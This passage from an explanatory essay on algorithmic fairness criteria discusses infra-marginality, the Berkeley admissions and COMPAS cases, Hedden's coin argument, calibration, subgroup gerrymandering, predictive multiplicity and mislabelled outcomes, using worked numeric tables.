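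Baer and colleagues note that exact cancellation is unusual unless someone constructs the variables to produce it, but developers do construct scores in ways that produce it. Training an optimal score means weighting the inputs until group membership adds no further predictive information, and enforcing separation means adjusting the score until the groups' differences cancel. For this reason, Kilbertus and colleagues argue that violations of faithfulness arise naturally in the design of predictors.

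An analyst could avoid the problem by applying faithfulness only to features that existed before anyone built a score. If the original feature is the financial record, it is independent of group among people with the same outcome, whereas if it is wealth, repayment is independent of group among people with the same wealth. These patterns are easy to tell apart, but the analyst must know which column is original, and the joint distribution doesn't contain that information.

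### When Berkeley's own data run out

Even if we agree that department choice is a resolving variable, that may not settle the Berkeley case. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed much of the theory of causal graphs, proposed imagining that all the female applicants kept their choice of department but changed their sex on the form. If we assume that nothing else influences both department choice and admission, we can calculate from the counts how many would have been admitted. In the four departments above, it would have been 35.3% of the women, compared with the 35.1% who were.

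That tiny average difference hides larger differences within departments. Department A admitted 22 more women than it would have at its rate for men, while C and E together admitted 32 fewer. Bhadane and colleagues warn that biases in different departments can cancel out, so an average effect of zero doesn't show that each department was fair.

Comparing rates within each department avoids this cancellation but can still mislead. The statistician William Kruskal pointed out in correspondence with Bickel that some unrecorded factor, such as an applicant's state of residence, may influence both where people apply and whether they get in. Suppose 100 men apply to a department, half of them strong candidates and half weak, and it admits 80% of the strong ones and 20% of the weak ones. Weak female candidates tend to avoid this department, so its 100 female applicants are all strong, and it admits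 half of them. Both sexes have an admission rate of 50%, even though a strong man has an 80% chance of getting in and an equally strong woman has a 50% chance.

Bhadane and colleagues derived a test for a direct effect of sex on admission that allows for such factors. If there is no direct effect, then for any department, the share of all women who apply there and get in plus the share of all men who apply there and get rejected can't exceed 1. This is because the two shares come from separate groups, people the department would admit and people it would reject. The same limit applies with the sexes swapped. A sum above 1 would be evidence of a direct effect, provided the other assumptions hold, such as that no hidden factor is related to sex.

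They applied this test to the six largest departments and found no violations in a million draws from the range of distributions that the data support. They conclude that fairness is "undecidable" from these data, which could have arisen with or without a direct effect of sex.

The Berkeley counts would have passed this test whatever the admission decisions had been. A department can exceed the limit only if a large share of the men and a large share of the women apply to it. Even for the four departments in the table, these two shares never add up to more than 0.59.

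Even if there were no hidden factors, equal rates would not prove that sex played no part. A department could toss a coin for each applicant, admitting men only on heads and women only on tails. Half of each sex would get in, yet changing any applicant's sex would reverse the decision. Bhadane and colleagues use an example like this to show that a direct effect can leave no statistical trace. But if there are no hidden factors, a real difference in rates within a department does show that sex affected admission.

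### Is the fault in the criteria or in the world?

One could argue that the criteria correctly treat the two scenarios alike. In both, someone in group b who would repay has a 50% chance of a loan under R*, while someone in group a who would repay has a 98% chance. If fairness is about who suffers from the lender's mistakes, the scenarios are equally unfair.

If fairness is about the reasons for a decision, at least one of the identical verdicts must be wrong. X3 is more acceptable than X1 because wealth affects whether people repay, whereas the languages they speak at home do not. This difference is a fact about the world, so examining the predictor more closely wouldn't reveal it.

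The fairness of the wealth scenario is also debatable. Hardt and colleagues say only that using wealth "does not naturally seem directly discriminatory". If one group is poorer because of past discrimination, scoring people by wealth carries the effects of that discrimination into lending. The same disagreement arises over department choice at Berkeley, and a causal graph can show where it lies but cannot resolve it.

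Baer and colleagues make a more damaging argument against separation. They think it suits cases where the features result from the outcome, as in the profiling scenario, but is misleading where the features cause the outcome. In their example of a suitable case, an advertiser is looking for programmers. Being a programmer leads people to visit a programming website, so an advertiser who relies on those visits satisfies separation. But most predictions are about the future, so the features usually come before the outcome. If the advertiser instead wants to predict who will click on the advertisement, relying on the same visits no longer satisfies separation.

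When the features are causes of the outcome, separation can rule out a feature that is unrelated to group. Baer and colleagues use the example of a loan's interest rate, which affects repayment but in their example is unrelated to race. Suppose half of each group has a low rate and half has a high rate. In group a, 90% repay at the low rate and 80% at the high rate. In group b, the figures are 60% and 20%. If a predictor labels everyone with a low rate as likely to repay, its true positive rate is 53% in group a and 75% in group b. It fails separation even though its only input has the same distribution in both groups. To satisfy separation with causal features, a developer generally has to use group membership to cancel the differences between groups, as in the construction of R̃ in the wealth scenario.

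This is a good reason to doubt separation as a definition of fairness in lending, where wealth and debts come before repayment. It is a weaker objection to measuring error rates, since the gap in the interest-rate example is real and someone might still want to know about it. The other oblivious criteria also fail to distinguish the two scenarios. R* satisfies sufficiency in both, including the one where the lender profiles applicants, and R* and R̃ both violate independence in both.

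Hardt and colleagues accept that their own proposal has this limit. They write that satisfying an oblivious measure should not count as conclusive proof of fairness, and that violating one does not prove unfairness. They recommend using such measures to find possible problems, which domain experts then need to investigate. For the lender with true positive rates of 98% and 50%, that would mean asking what its features measure and why they differ between the groups.

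## Can a predictor fail while holding everyone to one standard?

Groups can have different error rates even when everyone faces the same rule. Suppose a court perfectly estimates each defendant's true risk, meaning the chance of reoffending given everything the court knows about that person. It detains everyone whose risk is above 50% and releases the rest. Half of each group has a risk of 20%. The other half has a risk of 80% in group a and 60% in group b. As in the COMPAS dispute, reoffending is the "positive" outcome, so a false positive means detaining someone who would not have reoffended.

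| Out of 100 defendants in each group | Group a | Group b |
|---|---|---|
| Detained, would have reoffended | 40 | 30 |
| Detained, would not have reoffended | 10 | 20 |
| Released, reoffends | 10 | 10 |
| Released, does not reoffend | 40 | 40 |
| False positive rate | 10/50 = 20% | 20/60 = 33% |
| True positive rate | 40/50 = 80% | 30/40 = 75% |
| Positive predictive value | 40/50 = 80% | 30/50 = 60% |

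The court treats equally risky people alike, but it fails separation and predictive parity. The people it detains in group b are closer to the threshold, so a larger share of them would not have reoffended. That share is 40% among people with a 60% risk, compared with 20% among people with an 80% risk.

Economists and statisticians call this problem infra-marginality. Comparing people at the margin, just above or below the threshold, shows whether two groups face the same standard, but error rates average over everyone on one side of the threshold, including people far from it. Ian Ayres described the problem in 2002 in work on racial disparities in policing, and *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) made it a central objection to error-rate criteria for algorithms.

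The case for a single threshold weighs the harm of detaining someone against the benefit of preventing a crime. If the harm is c and the benefit is b, then detaining a person with risk r is worthwhile when r × b is greater than c, or when r is above c/b. The court uses a 50% threshold, which implies that it considers the benefit of preventing a crime to be twice the harm of a detention. If b and c are the same for everyone, the threshold should be too.

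### An unequal court with the same table

Now suppose a second court detains people in group a if their risk is above 50%, but people in group b if their risk is above 30%. Its defendants also have a different mix of risks from the first court's.

| Risk | First court, group a | First court, group b | Second court, group a | Second court, group b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 50 detained | – | 50 detained | 25 detained |
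| 60% | – | 50 detained | – | – |
| 40% | – | – | 25 released | 25 detained |
| 20% | 50 released | 50 released | – | 50 released |
| 0% | – | – | 25 released | – |

The second court detains people in group b whom it would have released if they belonged to group a. Yet it produces the same eight counts as the first, so any calculation that uses only A, Ŷ and Y gives the same result for both courts. In group b, for example, the second court detains 25 people with an 80% risk of reoffending and 25 with a 40% risk, of whom 20 and 10 would have reoffended. That makes 30 true positives and 20 false positives, the same as in the first court.

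An analyst who also knew each person's true risk could see the double standard by checking how the predictor classifies people with a 40% risk. The eight counts give only the average risk on each side of the threshold, and many thresholds fit the same averages.

Corbett-Davies and Goel point out that a higher false positive rate may mean that a group faces a lower threshold or that it has a higher base rate. Knowing the base rates isn't enough to explain the difference, because false positive rates depend on the whole distribution of risk. In the example, group b has the higher false positive rate even though its base rate is lower, 40% against 50%.

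### Broward County

Corbett-Davies and Goel looked for infra-marginality in the data from Broward County, Florida, that ProPublica had used to examine COMPAS. Police rearrested 21% of the black defendants and 12% of the white defendants for violent offences. Corbett-Davies and Goel estimated each person's risk of such an arrest with a regression model that used every feature in the dataset, including COMPAS's score for violence. They supposed that society would detain four people to prevent one violent crime, which implies a threshold of 25%.

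With that threshold for everyone, black defendants had a much higher false positive rate. Corbett-Davies and Goel calculated that thresholds of 17% and 31% would equalise the rates with the least loss. Their text gives 17% for black defendants and 31% for white defendants, but the two must be reversed. A lower threshold for black defendants would widen the gap, and they later say that the separate thresholds are too strict for white defendants and too lenient for black defendants.

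At the margin, the court would then detain about six white defendants for each violent crime prevented, but only about three black defendants. Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that this could hurt both groups. White defendants with risks between 17% and 25% would be detained for too small a benefit. Black defendants with risks between 25% and 31% would be released, and if most violence happens within communities, black communities would suffer most of the resulting crimes.

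This claim is about each community's total harms and benefits, though an individual black defendant with a risk of 28% clearly gains from the change. It also depends on risk estimates based on arrests rather than crimes. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that police may arrest black and white people at different rates for the same conduct, though they think this is less of a problem for violent offences than for minor ones.

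The argument is stronger in medicine, where the decision is supposed to benefit the patient. A later revision of *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* uses survey data on about 15,000 American adults to estimate the risk of diabetes from age, body mass index and race. About 11% of Asian Americans and 9% of white Americans have the disease. If doctors offer a blood test to everyone with a risk of at least 1.5%, they will test 81% of Asian Americans and 69% of white Americans. Among people without diabetes, the figures are 79% and 67%, so false positive rates are unequal too.

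Doctors could test 75% of each group by raising the threshold to 2.2% for Asian Americans and lowering it to 1% for white Americans. Some Asian Americans would then miss a worthwhile test, and some white Americans would be tested unnecessarily. Nobody else would benefit from either change, so it is hard to see how this would be fairer.

The revision also includes a theorem showing that such gaps are normal when groups' risks are spread continuously between 0 and 1. For almost every combination of risk distributions, the policy that maximises total benefit violates independence and has unequal false positive rates. "Almost every" means that a randomly chosen combination has zero probability of being an exception. The theorem doesn't imply that gaps are usually large, because it counts any departure from exact equality as a violation, even a tenth of a percentage point.

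### Does a gap reveal poor data?

Hardt and colleagues argued that requiring equal error rates encourages decision-makers to collect better data on groups whose outcomes they predict badly. This assumes that the group with the worse error rate also has the worse predictions, which was not true in Broward County.

Corbett-Davies and Goel measured the quality of the predictions by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen person who reoffends has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who does not. The AUC was 0.76 for black defendants and 0.75 for white defendants. These figures don't show a shortage of data on black defendants, so they give a county no reason to respond to the gap in false positive rates by collecting more. A county could even have closed the gap by throwing away data on black defendants.

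This is a serious problem for predictive equality, the half of separation that covers false positive rates. Full separation is harder to exploit this way, because throwing away data on black defendants would also reduce the share of black reoffenders the court detains, and would probably leave a gap in true positive rates.

The incentive argument is stronger in the invented example. The AUC there is 0.80 in group a and 0.71 in group b, so the court's predictions are worse for the group with the higher false positive rate. Suppose new data could divide the 50 people with a 60% risk into 30 certain to reoffend and 20 certain not to. The court could release those 20, and group b's false positive rate would fall to zero.

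A court can apply a single threshold on true risk to everyone and still know more about some people than others. Corbett-Davies and Goel note that when features are uninformative, a group's estimated risks cluster around its average, so two people may both get an estimate of 60% even though a fuller file would give them very different ones. Whether a gap in error rates reflects this lack of information can differ from case to case, and the Broward figures settle it only for one county and one set of features.

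### People, coins and rooms

The philosopher Brian Hedden turned infra-marginality into a general argument about what fairness requires. In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (Hedden, 2021), he imagines giving each person a random biased coin, labeled with its true chance of landing heads, and assigning the people at random to room A or room B. A predictor uses the number on each person's coin as their score and predicts heads if it is above 0.5.

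Room A has 12 people with coins labelled 0.75 and 8 with coins labelled 0.125. Room B has 10 with coins labelled 0.6 and 10 with coins labelled 0.4. Hedden assumes that the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels imply, so each room has 10 "heads people" out of 20.

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of heads people | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Average score of tails people | 0.31 | 0.48 |
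| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Positive predictive value | 75% | 60% |
| Negative predictive value | 88% | 60% |
| False positive rate ÷ false negative rate | 3 | 1 |
| Overall error rate | 20% | 40% |
| Share predicted heads | 60% | 50% |
| Predicted heads ÷ actual heads | 1.2 | 1.0 |

Hedden lists eleven statistical criteria from the literature. The predictor violates ten of them, one for each row of the table, and satisfies only calibration by group. Yet it ignores the rooms, uses the one relevant fact about each person, and predicts as well as anyone could. Hedden concludes that it is perfectly fair, so none of the ten criteria is necessary for fairness. The usual incompatibility theorems assume unequal base rates, but here the base rates are equal.

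Hedden argues that prizes and penalties could depend on the coin-toss guesses without making the predictor any less fair. This is his reply to the objection that guessing coin tosses affects nobody and so can't be fair or unfair. He also gives a version without coins, in which the people scored by any well-calibrated predictor of loan default or reoffending are divided at random between two rooms. Depending on who is in which room, the predictor may violate the same ten criteria. People may have come to have their features through injustice, but the predictor isn't unfair to anyone because of their room.

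Hedden's conclusion concerns only whether a predictor is unfair to individuals because of their group, not whether its use is good for society. He also allows that a violation may be evidence of unfairness, since it may indicate, for example, that the predictor relies on group membership. The strength of that evidence depends on the base rates and on how many clear and unclear cases each group contains.

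### Replies to Hedden

One counterexample refutes the claim that a criterion is always necessary, so the most promising reply is a narrower claim. Hedden himself says that rooms are unlike races. Nobody has been oppressed for being in room B, and being there doesn't affect how a coin lands. The coin example wouldn't refute the claim that error rates must be equal between groups with a history of oppression, but anyone making that claim would need an argument for it.

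Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022), in *People are not coins*, distinguish predictions about people from predictions about coins. A coin's probability of landing heads describes that coin, and someone could check it by tossing the coin many times. A court can't release the same defendant a thousand times, so it predicts what one person will do from what similar people did. Viganò and colleagues compare a car insurer that sets your premium from your own driving with one that uses the accidents of people your age. They argue that the second practice is wrong unless something justifies it, because it fails to treat you as an individual.

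A large benefit might justify the harm from misclassification, but Viganò and colleagues suggest that fairness could also require this harm to be "proportionate" across groups, and that separation might make it so. They don't define proportionate harm or show that separation achieves it. Their reply shows that the coin example leaves the question open for most real predictors. It is weaker against Hedden's version without coins, which can use a predictor trained on other people's data.

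Some defenders of separation instead redefine a mistake as being wrong about whether a person's risk was above the threshold, not about whether that person reoffended. By this standard, Hedden's predictor and the first court make no mistakes, but the second court does, because it detains people in group b with a risk of 40%. This version gives the intuitively right verdict on all three, but it is no longer oblivious. We can't check it from the table of counts, because Y records what people did, not how risky they were.

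Comparing only similar people has the same drawback, because the analyst needs their features to match them. In *Effects of Matching on Evaluation of Accuracy, Fairness, and Fairness Impossibility*, Honenberger, Ola and colleagues describe a proposal by Beigang to match members of the two groups on their features before comparing error rates. In the first court, only the people at 20% have counterparts in the other group, and the court releases all of them, so the gap disappears.

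Other critics target calibration, the one criterion that survives Hedden's example. People often defend it by saying that a calibrated score "means the same thing" whatever someone's group. Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, objects that everyone belongs to many groups. She imagines Emily, a white woman aged 20, whose score of 8 is supposed to mean an 80% chance of the outcome. The score is calibrated by race and by age. Among people who score 8, the outcome occurs for 80% of white people and 80% of 20-year-olds, but for only 67.5% of women and 70% of white women aged 20.

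Deciding which figure is Emily's chance is an example of what philosophers call the reference class problem. Unless prediction is perfect, a score will always be miscalibrated for some group, such as the people it got wrong. Hu thinks simplified examples hide the problem, because the people in Hedden's rooms have no sex, age or race. The coins, unlike real people, also come with labels that already give the right answer.

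Hu's objection weakens the case for calibration without strengthening the case for error-rate criteria. She argues that every criterion based on group statistics has the same problem when used to draw conclusions about individuals. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, instead argues that in ordinary hiring we don't think a lack of calibration is enough to show unfair bias, and it is hard to see why algorithms should be different.

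Benjamin Eva has proposed a weaker requirement called base rate tracking, which requires the difference between two groups' average scores to equal the difference between their base rates. According to *Reevaluating COMPAS*, he considers it at least a necessary condition of fairness. Hedden's predictor meets it, since the average score and the base rate are both 0.5 in each room. But replacing calibration with base rate tracking doesn't remove the conflict with equal error rates. Stewart, Eva and colleagues (2024) prove in *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds* that base rate tracking also conflicts with separation except in trivial cases.

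### Who bears the mistakes

The best argument for comparing error rates holds even if everyone faced the same standard. In the first example, the court detains a third of the people in group b who would not have reoffended, compared with a fifth in group a. If group b is already poorer, the court's mistakes add to its disadvantages. People in group b can reasonably object to this even if they accept that the judge applied one rule to everyone.

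Hinsch (2026), in *Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination*, separates procedural fairness from distributive justice, which concerns who ends up with the benefits and burdens. On that distinction, the court's procedure may be fair while its results are still open to criticism. In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), the legal scholar Deborah Hellman takes an intermediate position. She treats a difference between groups in the ratio of false positive to false negative rates as possible evidence of unfairness, because it may show that a decision-maker errs on the side of caution with one group but not the other. In Hedden's rooms, however, the ratios are 3 and 1 although the predictor is equally cautious with both rooms.

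A false positive rate is also an imperfect measure of a group's burden. Corbett-Davies and Goel imagine that prosecutors begin to pursue minor drug offences that mostly involve black people, and that courts release the new defendants because they pose little risk of violence. The false positive rate for black defendants would fall. In the first court, suppose police arrest another 40 people from group b, none of whom would reoffend, and the court releases them all. The court still wrongly detains 20 people in group b, but out of 100 who would not reoffend instead of 60. The rate falls from 33% to 20%, the same as in group a, even though group b is worse off. The number of people wrongly detained per thousand residents would measure the burden better.

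A 33% rate also doesn't mean that every harmless person in group b has a 33% chance of detention, because the court always detains people at 60% risk and never those at 20%. As Hu notes, Clinton Castro and Michele Loi have stressed that equalising rates for whole groups doesn't equalise the chances of the individuals in them.

If detention does more harm to one group, the court can take this into account directly. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that such a difference could justify separate thresholds. Suppose that detaining someone from group b does 30% more harm than detaining someone from group a. Since the threshold is the harm of detention divided by its benefit, group b's threshold rises from 50% to 65%, and the court releases everyone in that group. The false positive rates are still unequal, at 20% for group a and 0% for group b, and the gap now favours group b. Unequal harm is a reason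 to weigh the harm to each group, but it doesn't follow that the false positive rates should match.

Hedden would often prefer to relieve the burden without changing the predictor. He compares the choice to a congestion charge that reduces traffic but costs poor drivers a larger share of their income. It may be better for a city to cut those drivers' income tax than to exempt them from the charge. Similarly, a government could leave an accurate risk score alone and spend money on reducing the disadvantages that raise people's risk. Hedden admits that this may be politically impossible, and that a company selling risk scores has no power over taxes or criminal justice policy. In some of those cases, he thinks there is good reason to change or stop using even a fair predictor.

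## Can a predictor pass while treating people unfairly?

A predictor can also pass an oblivious test while treating people in ways few would defend. Sometimes another criterion, computed from the same table of counts, would reveal the problem. In other cases no oblivious criterion would, because the table omits relevant information or records it wrongly.

### Careful with one group, careless with the other

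Barocas and colleagues imagine a company that hires from two groups at the same rate but chooses carefully in only one of them. Suppose each group has 100 applicants, 50 of them qualified, and the company hires 20 from each group. It interviews everyone in group a but picks names at random in group b.

| | Group a | Group b |
|---|---|---|
| Hired, qualified | 18 | 10 |
| Hired, unqualified | 2 | 10 |
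| Hiring rate | 20% | 20% |
| True positive rate | 18/50 = 36% | 10/50 = 20% |
| False positive rate | 2/50 = 4% | 10/50 = 20% |
| Positive predictive value | 18/20 = 90% | 10/20 = 50% |

The company satisfies independence, although a qualified person in group b is little more than half as likely to be hired as one in group a. Its hiring violates both separation and sufficiency. A more extreme version, in which the company hires qualified people from one group and unqualified people from the other, would also violate both. Dentcheva and Tian (2026), in *Fairness in Multi-Class Multi-Group Classification Problems via Contextual Coherent Risk Measures*, trace this version to Dwork and colleagues.

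The harm can continue after the hiring. A year later, 90% of the company's hires from group a will have done well, but only half of those from group b. Anyone who sees these records without knowing how the company hired may conclude that people in group b make worse employees, and a predictor trained on them may rate people in group b lower. Barocas and colleagues call this a "negative track record". They compare it to the "glass cliff", the tendency of struggling firms to appoint women and people of colour as chief executives and then replace them with white men when results are poor.

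This can happen without malice. A company that has mostly hired from group a may be better at judging members of that group, and a predictor trained mostly on group a may be less accurate for group b. Barocas and colleagues add that the second explanation assumes the groups differ in some way relevant to the prediction, since otherwise more data on one group would improve predictions equally for both.

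The company can calculate its hiring rates and positive predictive values but not the other two rates, because it never learns how the people it rejected would have performed. A gap in positive predictive values is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove carelessness, because these values can differ between groups that face the same threshold, as the court examples showed.

Carelessness towards everyone is harder to catch. If the company picked names at random in both groups, it would satisfy all three criteria, because the groups are equally qualified. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), an audit of résumé-screening tools, warns that a tool may appear unbiased only because it can't judge competence. The table of counts is enough to detect this, but only if you check accuracy as well as the gaps between groups.

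### Throwing information away

A lender can also satisfy calibration by group while refusing everyone in one group. Suppose that in each of two groups of 100 applicants, 50 people have a 90% chance of repaying and 50 have a 30% chance. The lender approves anyone with a score of at least 70%. It reads the files of group a and scores each person individually, but it ignores the files of group b and gives everyone the group's average, 60%, so it refuses them all.

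| | Group a | Group b |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 50 people at 90%, 50 at 30% | 100 people at 60% |
| Approved | 50 | 0 |
| Repayers approved | 45 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| Defaulters approved | 5 of 40 | 0 of 40 |

Every score is accurate, in that it equals the share of people with that score who repay. In group a, 90% of the people who score 90% repay, and 30% of those who score 30% do. In group b, 60% of the people who score 60% repay. The score also satisfies sufficiency, because no score occurs in both groups, so there are no repayment rates to compare between groups at the same score.

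This lender fails independence, with approval rates of 50% and 0% for the two groups, and separation, with true positive rates of 75% and 0%. The groups have the same base rate, and the lender would satisfy all three criteria if it read everyone's file, so the conflict between criteria doesn't excuse these failures.

The lender also loses money. If a repaid loan earns $300 and a default costs $700, lending to an applicant with a 90% chance of repaying earns $200 on average, so refusing the 50 in group b costs $10,000. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* uses this kind of lost profit to identify discrimination based on prejudice, which economists call "taste-based". But an inexperienced developer could produce the same scores by leaving out an important feature.

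A lender can also use calibrated scores for redlining, the illegal practice of denying loans to whole neighbourhoods. Corbett-Davies and Goel imagine a bank that scores applicants only by their zip code. If black and white applicants from the same zip code default at similar rates, the scores are calibrated by race. The bank can still refuse creditworthy black applicants because they live in areas with high default rates.

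This bank's predictor is blind, and it applies the same formula to everyone. Suppose 80% of the white applicants live in the north of a city and 80% of the black applicants live in the south. In the north, 80% of applicants have a 90% chance of repaying and the rest have a 30% chance. In the south, half have a 90% chance and half have a 30% chance. The average chance is 78% in the north and 60% in the south, so with the same cut-off of 70% the bank approves everyone in the north and nobody in the south.

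| | White applicants | Black applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate, scored by neighbourhood | 80% | 20% |
| Approval rate, scored individually | 74% | 56% |
| True positive rate, scored by neighbourhood | 84% | 25% |
| True positive rate, scored individually | 90% | 79% |

The redlining bank fails independence and separation, but so does a bank that reads every file and holds everyone to the same standard. The redlining bank's gaps are much larger, though an auditor who saw only its table would not know how small they could have been.

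A score can satisfy both calibration by group and equal false positive rates while being almost useless for one group. Corbett-Davies and Goel showed this with data from Broward County, keeping the detention threshold at 25%. They merged increasingly large sets of low-risk and high-risk black defendants and gave everyone in a merged set the set's average risk. Black defendants' average risk was below the threshold, so merging larger sets moved more of them below it, including some who would have reoffended.

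The false positive rates of black and white defendants became equal only when the AUC for black defendants had fallen from 0.76 to 0.57, barely better than guessing. The black defendants whom the court would still detain were selected largely by chance rather than by risk. Comparing true positive rates or AUCs between the groups would help to catch this. The AUC comparison is also oblivious, because it depends only on group, outcome and score.

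A calibration test can detect that a score leaves out group membership. COMPAS gives men and women the same score for the same record, although women reoffend less often than men with similar histories. In Broward County, fewer than 50% of women with a score of 7 reoffended, compared with more than 60% of men with that score. A calibration test by sex finds this gap. But a lender that ignored everything except group membership, and scored all applicants at their group's repayment rate, would pass a calibration test by group.

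### One table, two rules

A predictor can treat people within a group unequally without violating any oblivious criterion. In the first table of counts, group b had 20 repayers and 80 defaulters, and the lender approved 16 repayers and 16 defaulters. We can divide the group into two halves, such as women and men or the residents of two neighbourhoods, each with 10 repayers and 40 defaulters. Two rules can both produce the lender's totals even though only one treats the halves alike.

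| | First rule, each half | Second rule, first half | Second rule, second half | Whole group, either rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repayers approved | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 16 of 20 |
| Defaulters approved | 8 of 40 | 16 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 16 of 80 |
| True positive rate | 80% | 100% | 60% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 40% | 0% | 20% |

Under the second rule, the first half gets 26 loans and the second half gets 6. The totals for group b don't change, so both rules pass or both fail any criterion that compares only groups a and b. An analyst who wants to detect the unfairness in the second rule needs to know which half each person belongs to, and can then apply the same criterion with the halves as separate groups.

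*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) reports a real case in which overall rates hid gaps between groups. The study covered about 4.2 million applications for 1,746 positions at 156 employers. Applicants played online games, and models built by the company pymetrics used the results to recommend or reject them. Across all positions, the models recommended 52.5% of black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants. The ratio of these rates is 0.90, above the common minimum of 0.8.

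When Bommasani and colleagues checked each position separately, 10.6% of those with enough data had a ratio below 0.8 for black applicants and a statistically significant gap. These positions received about a quarter of all applications from black people. If the models had recommended black applicants for these positions at the same rate as the most successful racial group, they would have recommended another 11,513 applications. Bommasani and colleagues compare the pooled figures to those of a system that recommends only men as doctors and only women as nurses, which could still recommend men and women at equal overall rates.

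The 10.6% is a cautious estimate because it corrects for the number of positions tested. Without that correction, it would be 17.6%. But the data don't show how well anyone would have done the job, so we can't conclude from the gaps alone that the models misjudged black applicants. Dan Jurafsky, one of the study's authors, told Stanford (2026) that the team doesn't know what causes the disparities.

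Pooling can also hide differences between the stages of a single process. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) audited seven stages of hiring at Barcelona's public employment agency, using about 497,000 records of candidates considered for vacancies. The overall results for men and women were statistically indistinguishable, but they concealed substantial disparities.

### Too many subgroups to check

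Checking more attributes can still miss unfair treatment if the analyst checks them one at a time. Suppose a lender approves all the women in group a and all the men in group b, and refuses everyone else. If the four combinations of group and sex are equally common, the approval rate is 50% in each group and 50% for each sex, even though it is 100% for two of the combinations and 0% for the other two.

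A predictor can pass for each of two yes-or-no traits separately while treating people with a particular combination of them unfairly. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (2017) compares this to drawing electoral districts so that an unfair result looks fair. An analyst can expose the unfairness by making A a single attribute with four values, one for each combination. But twenty yes-or-no traits have more than a million combinations, and most would contain too few people to test.

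An auditor can instead search for the subgroup with the largest gap. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* proves that this search is essentially as hard as a standard machine learning problem, finding a rule that predicts slightly better than chance. Suppose a lender approves half of all applicants, and an auditor finds a way to split the applicants into two equal groups with approval rates of 70% and 30%. Guessing "approved" for everyone in the first group and "refused" for everyone in the second is right 70% of the time. Conversely, any rule that predicts the lender's decisions better than chance picks out a group with an above-average approval rate.

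The same result covers false positive rates, because the auditor can restrict the search to people with Y = 0. The search has no known method that is efficient in the worst case, but ordinary learning methods often work well enough in practice. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey, describes a 2019 study that found hidden gaps to be common. Several standard methods for making predictors fairer equalised rates across each attribute but left substantial gaps between combinations of attributes.

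These searches can find only subgroups that can be defined using the features in the auditor's data. Some later criteria, such as multicalibration, use features to set requirements for many overlapping subgroups at once.

### Equally accurate models that disagree

Two models can have identical tables and still approve different people. In group b, one model might refuse four repayers and approve 16 defaulters, while the other makes the same number of each kind of mistake about entirely different people. They would then disagree about 8 repayers and 32 defaulters, or 40% of the group, although both are right 80% of the time. Whether an applicant gets a loan could depend on which model the lender happened to keep.

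Researchers call this predictive multiplicity. According to *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026), earlier work found that it is greatest near the decision threshold and disproportionately affects people from minority groups. A refused applicant might reasonably ask why the lender used this model when an equally accurate one would have approved the loan.

Dentcheva and Tian describe research showing that training a model only for accuracy and group fairness can make predictions about individuals less consistent, with some changing when the developer retrains the model from a different random starting point. *Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability?* (2026) cites a study in which people routinely saw this kind of arbitrariness as unfair.

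However, the amount of disagreement varies. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) examined collections of models with similar accuracy and similar gaps in error rates between groups. Nearly 70% of people got the same prediction from every model, because the models mostly made the same mistakes. Earlier studies, including some that used the COMPAS data, often reported much less agreement, possibly in part because this study allowed only models with small gaps in error rates and limits on how each feature could affect the predicted risk.

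No oblivious criterion can detect arbitrary decisions of this kind, because it uses the joint distribution for only one model and not for the others the developer could have chosen. Dividing the group into finer subgroups may not help if the models disagree at random. The auditor has to train or obtain several models and compare their predictions for each person.

Retraining a model can also change whether it passes a group fairness criterion. Zhang and Chu cite research that found substantial differences in group fairness measures between training runs of the same model. A developer could therefore train twenty versions and release one that happens to pass.

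Arbitrariness may not always be unfair. If two applicants have the same prospects and the lender can make only one loan, a coin toss may be as good a method as any. The objection to arbitrariness is stronger when several employers use the same model, because its quirks can lead them all to reject the same person. Bommasani and colleagues found that, among people who applied to four positions, pymetrics models rejected 10% from all four. If each position had independently rejected 41.8% of applicants, the average rate, only about 3% would have been rejected from all four. Real differences in suitability may explain some of the gap, but each employer's own table could look fair either way.

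*Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) describes two credit models that made identical predictions on every case in the data. Gender influenced one model's decisions, while the other relied on variables such as income and tax history. An analyst with the full list of applicants and decisions could not tell the models apart.

### When the recorded outcome is wrong

So far, the recorded outcomes have been correct. Suppose instead that 50 of the 100 applicants in each group are suitable for a job, but past managers marked all 50 as suitable in group a and only 25 in group b. Measured against these labels, a predictor that copies the managers exactly has a true positive rate of 100% and a false positive rate of 0% in both groups. It satisfies separation and sufficiency but turns away half of the suitable people in group b. It violates independence, since the approval rates are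 50% and 25%, but independence can still hold in other cases where the recorded outcomes are wrong.

The best-known example is a commercial tool that American hospitals used to find patients for a programme of extra care, with dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, tools of this kind scored about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined the tool's use at one hospital. Patients with scores in the top 3% qualified automatically, and doctors considered others above the 55th percentile.

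The study covered 6,079 black patients and 43,539 white patients between 2013 and 2015. Obermeyer and colleagues had the tool's inputs, scores and objective, along with the patients' later costs and medical records. The tool did not use race. It was meant to find people with complex health needs, but its developers had trained it to predict patients' health care costs.

| Patients with the same score | Black patients | White patients |
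|---|---|---|
| Cost in the following year, at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Cost in the following year, top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Active chronic conditions, at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

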